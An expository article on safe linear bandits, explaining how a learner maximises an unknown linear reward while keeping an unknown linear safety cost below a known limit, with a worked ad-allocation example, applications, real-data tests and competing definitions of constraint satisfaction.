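# Safe linear bandits: maximising an unknown linear reward under an unknown linear constraint

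## The problem: an unknown reward and an unknown limit

In a safe linear bandit problem, a learner, usually a piece of software, repeatedly picks an action. Each action earns a reward but also produces harm or strain that must stay below a fixed limit. The learner knows the limit, but at first it does not know how much reward or harm each action brings, and it has to find out by acting. Researchers use the problem to model dose-finding in clinical trials, managing power grids and placing ads, where an action that exceeds the limit does damage even if the learner gains information from it.

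### Bandits, regret and two ways to explore

Safe linear bandits add a safety limit to an older problem, the multi-armed bandit. In that problem, a gambler faces a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown average payouts and chooses which one to play on each pull. He sees only the payout of the machine he has just played. He therefore has to use his pulls both to earn and to learn, and often needs different machines for the two. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) dates the study of such problems to a 1933 paper by Thompson.

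Trying every machine is impractical when there are thousands of them, or infinitely many. A linear bandit assumes that the rewards of different actions are related. Each action is a vector x of d numbers, and its mean reward is θᵀx = θ₁x₁ + … + θ_d x_d, where the unknown vector θ is the same for every action. Data on one action therefore improves the estimates for others. After each action, the learner observes θᵀx plus random noise.

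Learners are usually judged by their regret, which is the total mean reward they lose by not playing the best action in every round. If the best action has a mean reward of 1 and the learner plays one with a mean of 0.7, regret goes up by 0.3, whatever the noise in that round. Papers often call this version "pseudo-regret". A learner that gets stuck on a bad action has regret proportional to the number of rounds T. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. For actions on the unit sphere, *Linearly Parameterized Bandits* (Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis, 2008) proves that the best achievable regret is of order d√T, so a hundred times as many rounds give only ten times as much regret.

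A learner can choose actions by optimism, which means acting as if the unknown parameters took the most favourable values that the data allow. Suppose it estimates the mean reward of one action at 0.90 ± 0.05 and that of another at 0.60 ± 0.50. An optimistic learner tries the second, because its mean reward could be as high as 1.10, compared with 0.95 for the first. Further trials either confirm that the second action is better or narrow its range until the learner goes back to the first.

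Thompson sampling uses randomness instead. In each round, it draws one value of the unknown parameter from its probability distribution given the data so far, plays the action that would be best if that value were true, and records the reward (*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling with Infinite Action Spaces*, 2025). The probability of playing an action is therefore about the same as the probability that it is the best one. In *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) attribute the method's wide use to the range of problems it handles with modest computation.

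### The full statement

Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh (2023), in *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits*, state the safe version in what is now the usual form. The learner knows a set 𝒳 of actions and a threshold b. It does not know the reward vector θ or a second vector a, the constraint vector. In each round t = 1, …, T it chooses an action x_t from 𝒳 and then observes two noisy readings:

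y_t = θᵀx_t + ε_t (reward)

z_t = aᵀx_t + η_t (safety cost)

Every choice has to satisfy

aᵀx_t ≤ b.

The actions in 𝒳 that satisfy this inequality make up the feasible set. The learner does not know which actions those are, because it does not know a. The best safe action, x*, is the one with the highest mean reward in the feasible set, and regret after T rounds is

R_T = Σ_t θᵀ(x* − x_t).

The benchmark is the best *safe* action, so a learner is not penalised for missing rewards that it could get only by breaking the limit. The limit applies to the mean aᵀx_t, so single readings z_t may exceed b, as *Safe Quantum Stochastic Linear Bandits* (Zhang, Wu and Lin, 2026) makes explicit. A limit on the mean can still control how often failures happen. If z_t is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, its mean is the probability of failure, and the constraint caps that probability at b.

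The learner must also respect the limit "with high probability", meaning that the probability that all T rounds comply is at least 1 − δ, for some small δ that the designer picks. A learner that relies on noisy readings cannot be certain of complying, because an unlucky run of noise can make a dangerous action look safe.

An unsafe action can earn more than x*, which makes its term in the regret sum negative. Gangrade and Saligrama (2025), in *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling*, therefore count only the positive terms. The two definitions give the same regret for a learner that never breaks the limit, because no safe action earns more than x*.

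Gangrade and Saligrama also allow several limits at once, each represented by a row of a matrix. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024) lets the action set change from round to round, for instance because a different customer has arrived. The main difficulty is already present with a single limit and a fixed action set.

### Two ad types

A platform fills its advertising slots with two types of ad. In each round it gives a share x₁ of the slots to the first type and a share x₂ to the second, and leaves the rest empty, where x₁, x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. Let θ = (1, 0.5), a = (0.8, 0.2) and b = 0.4. Per slot, the first type earns twice as much as the second and causes four times as much of what the platform wants to limit, such as complaints.

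| Action (x₁, x₂) | Mean reward θᵀx | Mean safety cost aᵀx | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | yes |
| (1/2, 0) | 1/2 | 0.4 | yes |
| (0, 1) | 1/2 | 0.2 | yes |
| (1/3, 2/3) | 2/3 | 0.4 | yes |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.8 | no |

Without the limit, the platform would show only the first type, for a reward of 1 and a safety cost of 0.8, twice what the limit allows. With the limit, the feasible set is a four-sided figure whose corners are the first four rows of the table. A linear reward reaches its maximum at a corner, so the best safe action is the corner with the highest reward, (1/3, 2/3), where the reward is 2/3. All the slots are filled at this corner, so x₂ = 1 − x₁ and the safety cost is 0.2 + 0.6x₁, which reaches the limit of 0.4 at x₁ = 1/3.

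There is also a proof that needs no list of corners. The reward vector splits as θ = (5/6)a + (1/3)(1, 1), so for every feasible x

θᵀx = (5/6)aᵀx + (1/3)(x₁ + x₂) ≤ (5/6)(0.4) + 1/3 = 2/3.

The factor 5/6 is the rate at which the platform's best mean reward increases with the limit b. If the platform raised b by 0.06, its best mean reward would go up by 0.05.

Gangrade and Saligrama write the problem as an ordinary linear programme: maximise θᵀx subject to aᵀx ≤ b and x in 𝒳. In this example, if the platform knew θ and a, a solver would find x* at once, and the platform could play it in every round with zero regret. The difficulty is that the platform has to learn θ and a from its own actions, which are subject to the limit even while it learns.

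If the platform estimates both vectors and hands the estimates to the solver, an error in a can make it either break the safety limit or lose a little reward, depending on the error's direction. Suppose the platform has θ right but estimates a as (0.7, 0.2) when it is really (0.8, 0.2). The solver returns (0.4, 0.6), with a predicted safety cost of exactly 0.4. The true cost is 0.44, so the platform breaks the limit in every round until the estimate improves. With an equal error in the other direction, the estimate is (0.9, 0.2) and the solver returns roughly (0.29, 0.71). This is safe, with a true cost of about 0.37, but the platform loses about 0.024 of reward per round.

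Errors in θ do less harm. If the platform knows a but wrongly believes that θ = (1, 0.2), the solver returns (1/2, 0). That loses 1/6 of reward per round but doesn't violate the constraint, since θ plays no part in deciding whether an action is safe. The learner can therefore be optimistic about rewards without risking safety. Optimism about the constraint is riskier, particularly here, because x* lies exactly on the limit and leaves no room for error.

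### What each assumption does

Hutchinson and colleagues, like most researchers on this problem, make a few technical assumptions. Without these assumptions, the learner could not safely choose its first action.

**Bounded vectors.** Every action has length at most 1, and the learner knows a number S_a that is at least the length of a (and a similar number for θ). In the first round it has no data, so it uses S_a to find safe actions. Since aᵀx ≤ ‖a‖‖x‖ ≤ S_a‖x‖, any action of length at most b/S_a is safe, whichever way a points. In the ad example, a has length about 0.82. If the platform knows only that the length is at most 1, it can safely play any action of length up to 0.4, such as 30% of slots for the first type, 20% for the second and half the slots empty. The best safe action has length 0.75, so the platform can reach it only by collecting evidence about a from smaller actions. If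 b were larger than S_a, no action could break the limit and the problem would be an ordinary linear bandit.

**The noise is sub-Gaussian.** It has mean zero given the past, and large errors are about as rare as under a normal distribution, or rarer. Formally, E[exp(λε_t)] ≤ exp(λ²ρ²/2) for every real number λ, where the expectation is conditional on the past and the current action, and ρ acts as a standard deviation. Mean-zero noise that stays within an interval of width 1 satisfies this bound with ρ = 1/2. If the platform repeats one action 1,000 times with independent noise of this kind, its average reading is off by more than 0.05 with probability at most about 1.4%. The learner needs such guarantees to build a confidence set, a region around its estimate that contains the true vector with high probability. The condition on the past matters because the learner chooses each action using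 earlier readings, so the data don't come from independent experiments.

**A threshold above zero.** The empty action x = 0 has a safety cost of 0 for every possible a, so when b > 0 it is safe with a margin of b. The learner needs this margin to learn about a, because the reading z_t at x = 0 is pure noise. If b were 0, the bound b/S_a would also be 0, and the learner would know only the empty action to be safe.

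**Scaled-down actions.** The action set is star-convex around the origin, meaning that if it contains x, it also contains γx for every γ between 0 and 1. The constraint value shrinks in proportion to γ, so the learner can safely test any mix of ads at a small enough scale. Giving all slots to the first type has a constraint value of 0.8. Giving it 40% of them lowers the value to 0.32 and still yields information about the unknown number a₁. The signal shrinks but the noise does not, so at 40% scale the platform needs about six times as many trials for the same precision.

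Papers differ on this last condition, which affects which theorems apply. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) requires the origin to lie in the interior of a convex action set. The ad example does not meet this requirement because shares cannot be negative, so the origin is a corner of the set. The example does meet the conditions of Hutchinson and colleagues.

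Some platforms cannot leave slots empty. Then x₁ + x₂ = 1, and the origin is not an available action. For such cases, Pacchiano and colleagues assume that the learner knows another action x₀ whose safety cost is strictly below the limit, which could be a company's current policy. In the example, x₀ could be (0, 1), which has a safety cost of 0.2, and the platform could explore by moving a few slots at a time from the second type to the first. They call this knowledge "absolutely necessary" because the constraint applies from the first round. That is true if no violation is acceptable, but Gangrade and Saligrama also study a weaker requirement under which the learner can start without a known safe action. Pacchiano and colleagues first assume that the learner also knows the mean reward and safety cost of x₀, and then show how to drop that assumption.

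### How the formulation settled

The first paper to put a per-round safety limit of this kind on a linear bandit, by Amani and colleagues, had a different set-up. The learner minimises losses μᵀx subject to μᵀBx ≤ c, and it knows the matrix B and the number c. In the notation used here, θ = −μ, b = c and a = −Bᵀθ. The constraint vector is a known transformation of the reward vector, so a learner that works out θ can calculate a. It has to find a this way because it gets no reading z_t of the safety cost.

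In the ad example, this would require the platform to know beforehand that complaints about the first type of ad run at 0.8 times its reward, and complaints about the second at 0.4 times. (The matrix B with −0.8 and −0.4 on the diagonal gives a = (0.8, 0.2).) Few platforms know these ratios. The assumption fits better where one unknown quantity determines both the reward and the constraint. Amani and colleagues had in mind cases like electricity pricing, where how customers respond determines both the cost of running the grid and the strain on it.

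*Safe Linear Thompson Sampling* (Moradipari, Amani and colleagues, 2019; published 2021) gave the constraint its own unknown vector, separate from the reward's, and let the learner observe a noisy measurement of the safety cost after each action. Clicks and complaints can then be unrelated, as long as the platform counts both. Neither setting is a special case of the other, because the learner in the earlier one gets less feedback but knows more about the structure. Pacchiano and colleagues report that their algorithm keeps its regret rate in the earlier setting only in special cases, such as convex action sets with B equal to the identity matrix.

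The separated version became the standard. Hutchinson and colleagues credit it to Moradipari's group, as does *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024). *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (2020) kept the separate vectors and the two readings, and assumed a known safe action that need not be the origin. Zhang and colleagues (2026) still start from the same setup, but their learner uses a quantum computer.

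The name "safe linear bandits" has been used for more than one problem. *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2019) studies a learner whose expected *reward* must stay above a threshold in every round, with no separate safety cost, so its theorems address a different problem from the one here.

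## Why advertising and recommendation can be modelled this way

A platform that wants to maximise clicks while limiting complaints can count both, but only after it has shown an ad. This problem has most of the structure of a safe linear bandit. The model also assumes that both responses are linear, which is the assumption most likely to be wrong.

| Application | Action x | Reward | Safety cost | Threshold b |
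|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad allocation | share of slots for each type of ad | clicks | complaints | highest acceptable complaint rate |
| Recommendation | mix of topics, or features of a user and an item | engagement | reports of sensitive content | highest acceptable report rate |
| App notifications | weekly messages of each kind | visits to the app | opt-outs | highest acceptable opt-out rate |
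| Power grid | change in customers' demand | money saved | load on the grid | capacity |
| Clinical trial | patient's features, scaled by dose | benefit | toxicity | highest acceptable toxicity |

### From an application to x, θ, a and b

In the two-ad example, θ₁ and θ₂ are the click rates of the two types of ad, and a₁ and a₂ are their complaint rates. The numbers are realistic if rewards are measured in clicks per hundred slots and safety costs in complaints per thousand. The first type of ad then gets one click per hundred slots and 0.8 complaints per thousand, and b = 0.4 allows 0.4 complaints per thousand. A round could be an hour with 1,000 slots. At the end of the hour, the platform calculates its clicks per hundred slots and complaints per thousand, which are its readings y_t and z_t.

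For a recommender, the reward is engagement, such as clicks or minutes watched. Hutchinson and colleagues mention that a recommender may have to limit sensitive topics, and the reading z_t could be the share of viewers who report an item. Pacchiano and colleagues describe a less visible harm, where people are likely to click an item but it makes them watch less afterwards or not come back. A platform that counted only clicks would promote that item.

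Pacchiano and colleagues also give the example of a company that sends notifications from its app. The reward is customers' engagement with the app. The safety cost depends on the probability that a customer gets tired of the messages and opts out, and the company wants to keep churn, the rate at which it loses customers, below a threshold. The vector x could list how many offers, reminders and news alerts a customer gets per week. Platforms measure opt-outs. *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System* (2026) describes a 14-day randomised test on Douyin, a Chinese short-video app, that counted the users who revoked permission to send them notifications. The count rose by 0.0205% when the app decided at fixed intervals whether to send something, instead of following a plan made in advance.

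Power grids fit the table because their limits are linear in demand, and an operator can influence demand through prices. Amani and colleagues call their formulation of such problems an abstraction and a first step.

In clinical trials, the learner picks a dose for each patient. Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, describe a patient by a vector X_t of test results and let a known curve g, which rises from 0 to 1, turn the dose into a strength of effect. Mean benefit is g(dose)·θᵀX_t and mean toxicity is g(dose)·aᵀX_t. With x = g(dose)·X_t, these are θᵀx and aᵀx, so each patient brings a new action set, a line segment from the origin to X_t. (Their limit applies to the measured toxicity instead of its mean.)

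### Why the learner knows the threshold

A person or the design of a machine sets the limit b before the learner starts. A power line has a rated capacity. A trial protocol can state the highest acceptable rate of side effects, and a company can decide to lose no more than one subscriber in a thousand to a campaign. An agreement with a supplier can also set the limit. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Minimum Aggregated Revenue Constraints* (2025) studies minimum revenue guarantees, using the example of a film platform with several content providers. But no rule or contract specifies a. The number of people who will complain about an ad depends on who sees it, and the platform can learn it only by watching what they do.

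Past results can also supply the threshold. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh, 2020) starts from a baseline policy, such as earlier ad placements with known success rates, and requires each new action to achieve at least a fraction 1 − α of what the baseline achieves. If a platform's current feed brings back 50% of users the next day and α = 0.1, each new feed must bring back at least 45%. If μᵀx is the mean return rate, the requirement μᵀx ≥ 0.45 becomes aᵀx ≤ b with a = −μ and b = −0.45. Because b is negative, an empty feed (x = 0) is no longer safe, so the baseline has to serve as the known safe action.

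A threshold on complaints is easier to set than a penalty subtracted from the reward, because the platform can choose a limit of 0.4 at the start but cannot calculate the right penalty without knowing θ and a. Suppose that in the two-ad example it maximises θᵀx − λaᵀx for some fixed weight λ. With λ = 0.8 it gives every slot to the first type of ad, and complaints run at twice the limit. With λ = 0.9 it gives every slot to the second type and earns 1/2 instead of 2/3. The best safe action maximises this penalised reward only at λ = 5/6, and even there it ties with every other way of filling all the slots.

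A known threshold may still be badly chosen. The same 5/6 is the reward that the platform gives up per unit of b, so whoever sets the threshold does not know how much reward is lost until the learner has found out much about the reward and the constraint.

Some limits cannot be known in advance. A trial may require that a patient do no worse on a new drug than the same patient would have done on the standard one, but nobody observes that second outcome. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, Castro da Silva and Jensen, 2026) predicts the missing outcome from earlier data and adds a margin, so that the true value lies below the resulting bound with a chosen probability. It then uses the bound in place of the unknown threshold. This makes the learner more cautious, and the guarantee is weaker because it limits the proportion of violations instead of ruling them out.

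### What it means for responses to be linear

When actions are shares of slots, the reward and constraint are linear if the average number of clicks and complaints from each slot doesn't depend on how the platform fills the others. This is a mild assumption when the slots reach different people, but a poor one when the same person sees several of them, because the fifth ad for a pair of shoes is more annoying than the first.

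Recommenders often decide about one user and one item at a time, in which case x has to describe the pair. For example, a video app might use x = (1, g, n, gn), where g is 1 for a graphic video and 0 otherwise, and n is 1 for a new user and 0 otherwise. Let a = (0.02, 0.10, 0.01, 0.15) and b = 0.15.

| User and video | x | Complaint probability aᵀx |
|---|---|---|
| Long-standing user, ordinary video | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.02 |
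| Long-standing user, graphic video | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0.12 |
| New user, ordinary video | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.03 |
| New user, graphic video | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.28 |

Linear models are attractive because they leave little to learn. An app with a million users and a million videos has a trillion possible pairs, but here it needs to learn only four numbers about complaints. The model is also more flexible than the word "linear" suggests, because the response only has to be linear in the entries of x, and the designer may put anything into x. Including the product gn, for example, allows graphic videos to upset new users more than other users.

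Leaving out gn would be dangerous. Suppose x = (1, g, n) and the learner has tried every combination except showing graphic videos to new users. It would fit its data perfectly with a = (0.02, 0.10, 0.01) and predict a complaint probability of 0.13 for the remaining case, when the true probability is 0.28. After enough data, it would classify that case as safe. The confidence set would not reveal the error, because it measures only the uncertainty caused by noise and is built on the assumption that the linear form is correct. With gn included, the learner has no data on the fourth entry of a, so its uncertainty about the remaining case stays large and it does not show graphic videos to new users.

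With ten yes-or-no features and a constant, d = 11. Adding all 45 pairwise products of the features raises d to 56. The best achievable regret in an ordinary linear bandit can grow in proportion to d, so including every product may lead to about five times as much regret.

### Where the fit is loose

**Discrete ads.** A platform that fills thousands of slots an hour can treat its shares as continuous, but the problem is harder if it must give all its slots to one type of ad each round. Suppose it knows from experience that the second type is safe. Showing that type yields data about a₂ but none about a₁. If a₁ were only 0.3, the first type would also be safe and would earn twice as much, but the platform could not discover this without risking a violation, so it would lose 1/2 per round forever. Pacchiano and colleagues make the general point that, under hard enforcement, the problem has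 no solution when data on one item carries no information about the others. Shared features help, and so does showing a doubtful item with a small probability if the limit only has to hold on average over the random draw.

The model works well even when each round brings a new user, because the user's features go into x while θ and a stay the same. Hutchinson and colleagues note that their algorithm and its guarantee extend to action sets and thresholds that vary by round. Pacchiano and colleagues require the known safe action to be available to every user.

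The designer has to decide whether the limit applies to each user or to the average across users. If nine in ten users of the video app are long-standing, showing a graphic video to everyone gives an average complaint probability of 0.136, below the limit of 0.15, even though the probability for new users is 0.28. *Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression* (Hu, Simchi-Levi and Azizan, 2025) rules this out by requiring the limit to hold for every user separately. That seems right for anything one would call safety, but it reduces the reward.

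The standard model does not allow θ and a themselves to change, but notifications make such changes hard to avoid. The customers who mind notifications most opt out, so those who remain are more tolerant, and estimates of a from this group would be too low for new customers. Avery and colleagues offer a partial remedy for a population whose make-up drifts. They give recent data more weight and return to the standard policy every other round to keep that data fresh. Using the standard policy for half of all rounds is a major drawback.

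If every safety reading z_t arrived exactly 100 rounds late, the learner could still respect the limit by using older data and wider margins, though it would lose some reward. Incomplete counts do more damage, because a complaint that has not arrived yet looks like no complaint. Suppose half of all complaints arrive after the platform has finalised the round's count. The platform then estimates a as (0.4, 0.1) instead of (0.8, 0.2) and concludes that it may fill every slot with the first type of ad, expecting a complaint level of exactly 0.4 when the true level is 0.8. More data would only make it more confident in the wrong estimate, so it has to wait until the counts are complete or correct for the missing complaints.

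A learner that never observes the safety cost needs to know how that cost relates to the reward, as Amani and colleagues assume with their known matrix B. Few platforms could specify this relationship.

**Harms can be too rare to estimate.** At the best safe action in the ad example, an hour's 1,000 slots produce 0.4 complaints on average, so about two hours in three have none. Suppose the platform wants 95% confidence that the complaint rate for the second type of ad, which is truly 0.2 per thousand slots, is below 0.4. With the usual bound for sub-Gaussian noise, using ρ = 1/2 for a reading between 0 and 1, this takes about 37 million slots, or more than four years. An exact calculation for counts of rare events takes about 30,000 slots, or 30 hours, if the number of complaints equals its expected value.

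The standard confidence sets thus work poorly for rare harms, and better statistics recover much of the loss but not all of it. A harm that is ten times rarer still takes ten times as many slots to learn about, and for something like a suicide after a harmful recommendation, a learner should not find the rate by causing cases. The platform can instead limit a more common warning sign, such as reports or hidden posts. The guarantee then covers the warning sign, so its value depends on how closely the sign tracks the harm.

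**Nonlinear responses.** The direction of the curve determines whether a linear model underestimates or overestimates complaints at larger shares. Suppose complaints about the first type of ad grow with the square of its share, as 0.8x₁². A learner that tests x₁ = 0.4 measures a complaint level of 0.128, or 0.32 per unit of share, and predicts 0.32 for x₁ = 1. That prediction is under the limit, but the true level is 0.8, which is over it. If complaints instead rose quickly at first and then levelled off, the learner would overestimate them at larger shares, and the platform would lose reward without breaking the limit. Unfortunately, one would expect the harm from advertising to accelerate with repetition.

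Adding x₁² as a feature fixes the prediction, but the action set is then no longer star-convex. Scaling the vector (x₁, x₁²) by one half gives (x₁/2, x₁²/2), which does not correspond to any share of slots. Guarantees that rely on scaling actions down therefore no longer apply.

More general methods do not assume linearity. Pacchiano and colleagues extend their approach to nonlinear responses, with regret that depends on the eluder dimension, a measure of how long a learner can remain uncertain about a function while choosing which points to observe. Hu and colleagues remove this dependence and obtain regret of Õ(√T) for finitely many actions, while respecting the limit in every round with high probability. The platform must still specify a family of functions that contains the true response, and the family of possible safety costs must be closed under averaging. Their method also needs a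 safe action with a known cost that is the same for every user.

### Tests on real data

Most tests of safe linear bandits, including those by Hutchinson and colleagues and by Pacchiano and colleagues, use synthetic data. *Linear Bandits under Exact Sliding-Window Constraints* (Hosseini, Abbasi-Yadkori and Vakili, 2026) reports a test that is closer to a real recommender. The test is based on KuaiRand-1K, a record of 11.7 million interactions between 1,000 users and the videos on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform. In each round the learner recommends a category of video, and a rule limits how often any category may appear within a window of recent rounds. The results below are for 100 users over 5,000 rounds, with ten simulations per user.

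| Method | Average reward | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead, rarely updates its plan | 0.4844 | 0 |
| Picks the most promising category now allowed | 0.4876 | 0 |
| Adjustable penalty for violations | 0.4876 | 4,163.3 |
| Ignores the rule | 0.4980 | 4,240.8 |

The better of the two methods that obeyed the rule lost about 2% of the reward by doing so. The penalty method earned no more than this method and still broke the rule in most rounds, so in this test a penalty was a poor substitute for a constraint. But the clicks were simulated from click probabilities, and the test left out the harder half of the problem, which is learning the constraint parameter a. The learner knew the diversity rule completely and had to learn only the reward parameter θ.

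Related problems have been tested live. *DISCO* (2024) reports a randomised trial at the online fashion retailer ASOS, in which a bandit system decided which customers got which discount. Revenue was 1.12% higher than in a control group that received random discounts under the same cost controls. Those controls were fixed in advance, so again the system had no unknown harm to learn. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) describes a marketplace that ran LinUCB, an optimistic linear bandit algorithm, on five push messages, with 10% of choices made at random. It reports no safety limit. In an earlier test on the same kind of messages, which lasted several weeks, none of the candidate definitions of reward gave better results than the policy already in use. If real differences between messages are that hard to detect, a learner may need a lot of data to tell a safe message from an unsafe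 one.

Dragazis and Pacchiano do use real measurements with an unknown safety cost, but their data are NASA records of ageing lithium-ion batteries. Current is the dose, voltage change is the reward and temperature is the cost. They fit a linear model to about 100,000 samples and treat the fitted parameters as the true θ and a, so that they have something to compare the learner's estimates against. The responses are therefore linear by construction, although the features are realistic. Testing linearity would require scoring the learner against the recorded temperatures or, for an ad platform, against the complaints people actually made.

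## What counts as respecting the limit

So far the limit has applied to the mean safety cost of each action, in every round. Many papers on cautious bandits use a different rule, and a learner that satisfies one rule can badly violate another. Suppose the platform in the two-ad example gives every slot to the first type of ad in odd rounds and leaves every slot empty in even rounds. Its mean safety cost alternates between 0.8 and 0, so it averages 0.4, which equals the limit. Its mean reward alternates between 1 and 0.

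| Rule | Condition | Alternating platform |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost, every round | aᵀx_t ≤ b for every t | fails in odd rounds |
| Slowly growing risk | Σ_t max(aᵀx_t − b, 0) grows more slowly than T | fails |
| Mean cost of a randomised choice | E[aᵀx_t] ≤ b for every t, averaging over the learner's own draw | fails, though a coin toss passes |
| Budget for the whole run | Σ_t z_t ≤ bT | passes on average |
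| Baseline, in total | Σ_{s≤t} θᵀx_s ≥ (1 − α)r₀t for every t | passes |
| Baseline, every round | θᵀx_t ≥ (1 − α)r₀ for every t | fails in even rounds |
| Realised cost | P(z_t ≤ b) ≥ 1 − δ for every t | fails in odd rounds |

In the two baseline rows, r₀ is the mean reward of the platform's old policy. Here that policy shows only the second type of ad, so r₀ = 1/2. The example uses α = 0.1.

### Every round, or almost every round

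Gangrade and Saligrama measure violations by the risk of a run:

S_T = Σ_t max(aᵀx_t − b, 0).

If there are several limits, each round adds only the largest excess to the risk. For the alternating platform, an odd round adds 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. An even round's cost is 0.4 below the limit, but this leaves the risk unchanged. The risk after T rounds is therefore about 0.2T. Without the maximum in the formula, the odd and even rounds would cancel out.

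Hard enforcement requires the risk to stay at zero for the whole run, with high probability. Soft enforcement allows the risk to grow, but more slowly than T, so the average excess per round shrinks towards zero. The alternating platform satisfies neither. Suppose instead that it plays the best safe action except in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, when it gives every slot to the first type of ad. It then satisfies soft but not hard enforcement. After 10,000 rounds it has broken the limit 100 times and its risk is 40, or 0.004 per round.

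Soft enforcement does not cap the number of violations. A learner that exceeds the limit by 0.4/√t in round t violates it in every round, but its risk after 10,000 rounds is about 80. One round at 0.8 also adds as much risk as 40 rounds at 0.41, so risk is a poor measure for a drug if one large overdose is much worse than many slight ones. Soft enforcement seems best suited to harms that people will tolerate while the learner improves, such as irritation at badly chosen ads. Its advantage is that the learner can start without knowing a safe action.

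### Tossing a coin

In *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints*, the learner picks a probability distribution over actions in each round and draws its action from it. The limit applies to the distribution's expected cost, not to the cost of the action drawn. The alternating platform breaks the limit in odd rounds because it chooses (1, 0) with certainty. If it instead tossed a fair coin before every round and played (1, 0) on heads and (0, 0) on tails, its expected cost would be 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which is within the limit in every round. Over a long run, both versions of the platform incur a cost of 0.8 in about half their rounds, and the risk of each grows by 0.2 a round on average.

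If the platform can choose any shares, randomising does not raise the reward it can reach. The average of the two actions in the coin toss is (1/2, 0), which the platform could play directly for the same mean reward and mean cost. Randomising helps when the platform must give all its slots to one type of ad. Without randomising, its best choice is then the second type, for a reward of 1/2. If it picks the first type with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3, its expected cost is 0.4 and its expected reward is 2/3. With one limit and finitely many actions, randomising between two actions is always enough. With m limits, *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* shows that some best distribution uses at most m + 1 actions.

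Whether the coin toss is acceptable depends on the harm. Suppose a full dose of a drug has an 80% chance of causing a rash and half a dose has a 40% chance. If a separate coin toss decides whether each patient gets the full dose or none, every patient has a 40% chance of a rash, the same as if everyone took half. For a yes-or-no harm, then, the randomised rule protects each patient as well as the per-round rule does. It protects them less well if the damage grows faster than the dose, because patients who get the full dose then suffer more than twice the damage that half a dose would cause.

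"In expectation" means that the average is taken only over the learner's own draw. The learner still has to estimate a, so its distribution is guaranteed to respect the limit only with high probability. Hu and colleagues' per-user limit is of this kind, because it applies to the expected cost of the learner's draw.

### A budget for the whole run

*Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013) studies a learner with a fixed supply of one or more resources. Each action earns a reward and uses up some of the supply, and the run ends when total consumption of any resource exceeds its budget. In one example, an advertiser has several ads and a fixed amount of money. The platform shows one ad to each new visitor, and the advertiser pays a known price per click, but nobody knows how often people will click. Money not spent in the morning can be spent in the afternoon, so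 the limit applies only to total spending.

If the platform in the two-ad example has a budget of 0.4T for complaints, alternating uses up the budget almost exactly, as does playing (1, 0) in every round of the first half and then showing nothing. The budget applies to measured consumption, so a platform that gets more complaints than expected has to stop slightly early.

With a budget, the best plan may be to mix actions, even when no single action works well for long. Badanidiyuru and colleagues' simplest case has several actions, each of which earns 1 and uses one unit of its own separate resource. With two such actions and B units of each resource, a learner that sticks to one action earns B, while one that alternates earns 2B. Mixing doesn't help in the two-ad example, because the average of the platform's actions is itself an available action. If the average cost is at most 0.4, the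 average reward is therefore at most 2/3, which the best safe action earns without any violation. The budget does give the platform more freedom to learn. It can test (1, 0) at full scale on the first day and make up for it later with empty slots, without knowing in advance that any particular mix of ads is safe.

Gangrade and Saligrama describe this as "banking" safety and spending it later, and they consider it inappropriate when the limit has to hold in every round. The problem is clearest when each round affects a different person. If odd-numbered patients receive twice the permitted toxicity and even-numbered patients receive none, the average is exactly at the limit, but the second patient's unused margin does not protect the first patient. A budget makes sense when all the losses come out of one pool, such as an advertiser's account, a shop's stock, or the working hours of a complaints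 department that can clear Monday's backlog on Tuesday.

The same averaging can happen inside a round. The best safe action, (1/3, 2/3), respects the per-round limit, but it gives a third of the slots to an ad that would break the limit if everyone saw it. If the limit had to hold for each viewer separately, the platform could not show the first type of ad at all, and its best reward would fall from 2/3 to 1/2. So how the designer defines a round can matter as much as the formula.

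Budget guarantees also depend on accurate records of consumption. *Corruption-Robust Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) allows for corrupted records. Its methods never exceed the recorded budget, and any true overrun is at most the total error in the records. This bound is useful when only a few days of data are bad. If half of all complaints go missing every day, the permitted overrun grows in proportion to T and the guarantee is of little use.

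### Keeping up with a baseline

*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) describes a manager who lets a new algorithm handle some of the company's traffic but will shut it down if it loses too much compared with the company's current strategy, even though it might do better in the long run. The paper therefore requires that, after every round, the algorithm's total mean reward is at least a fraction 1 − α of what the current strategy would have earned. This is called a conservative bandit problem.

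Their algorithm first finds the action that an optimistic learner would choose. It then checks whether the total would still be high enough if θ took the least favourable value in the confidence set. If so, it plays that action, and otherwise it plays the baseline. Each baseline round builds up credit, which *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) calls a "conservative budget". In the two-ad example, the baseline earns 0.5 and the rule requires only 0.45, so the platform saves 0.05 per baseline round. Nine such rounds save enough for one experiment that earns nothing. Kazerouni and colleagues prove that the extra regret from this caution doesn't grow with T.

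The alternating platform passes the cumulative test because it starts with a good round. If it started with an empty round, it would fail after round 1, with a total of 0 against a required 0.45. It would fail again after rounds 3, 5, 7 and 9, and pass from then on.

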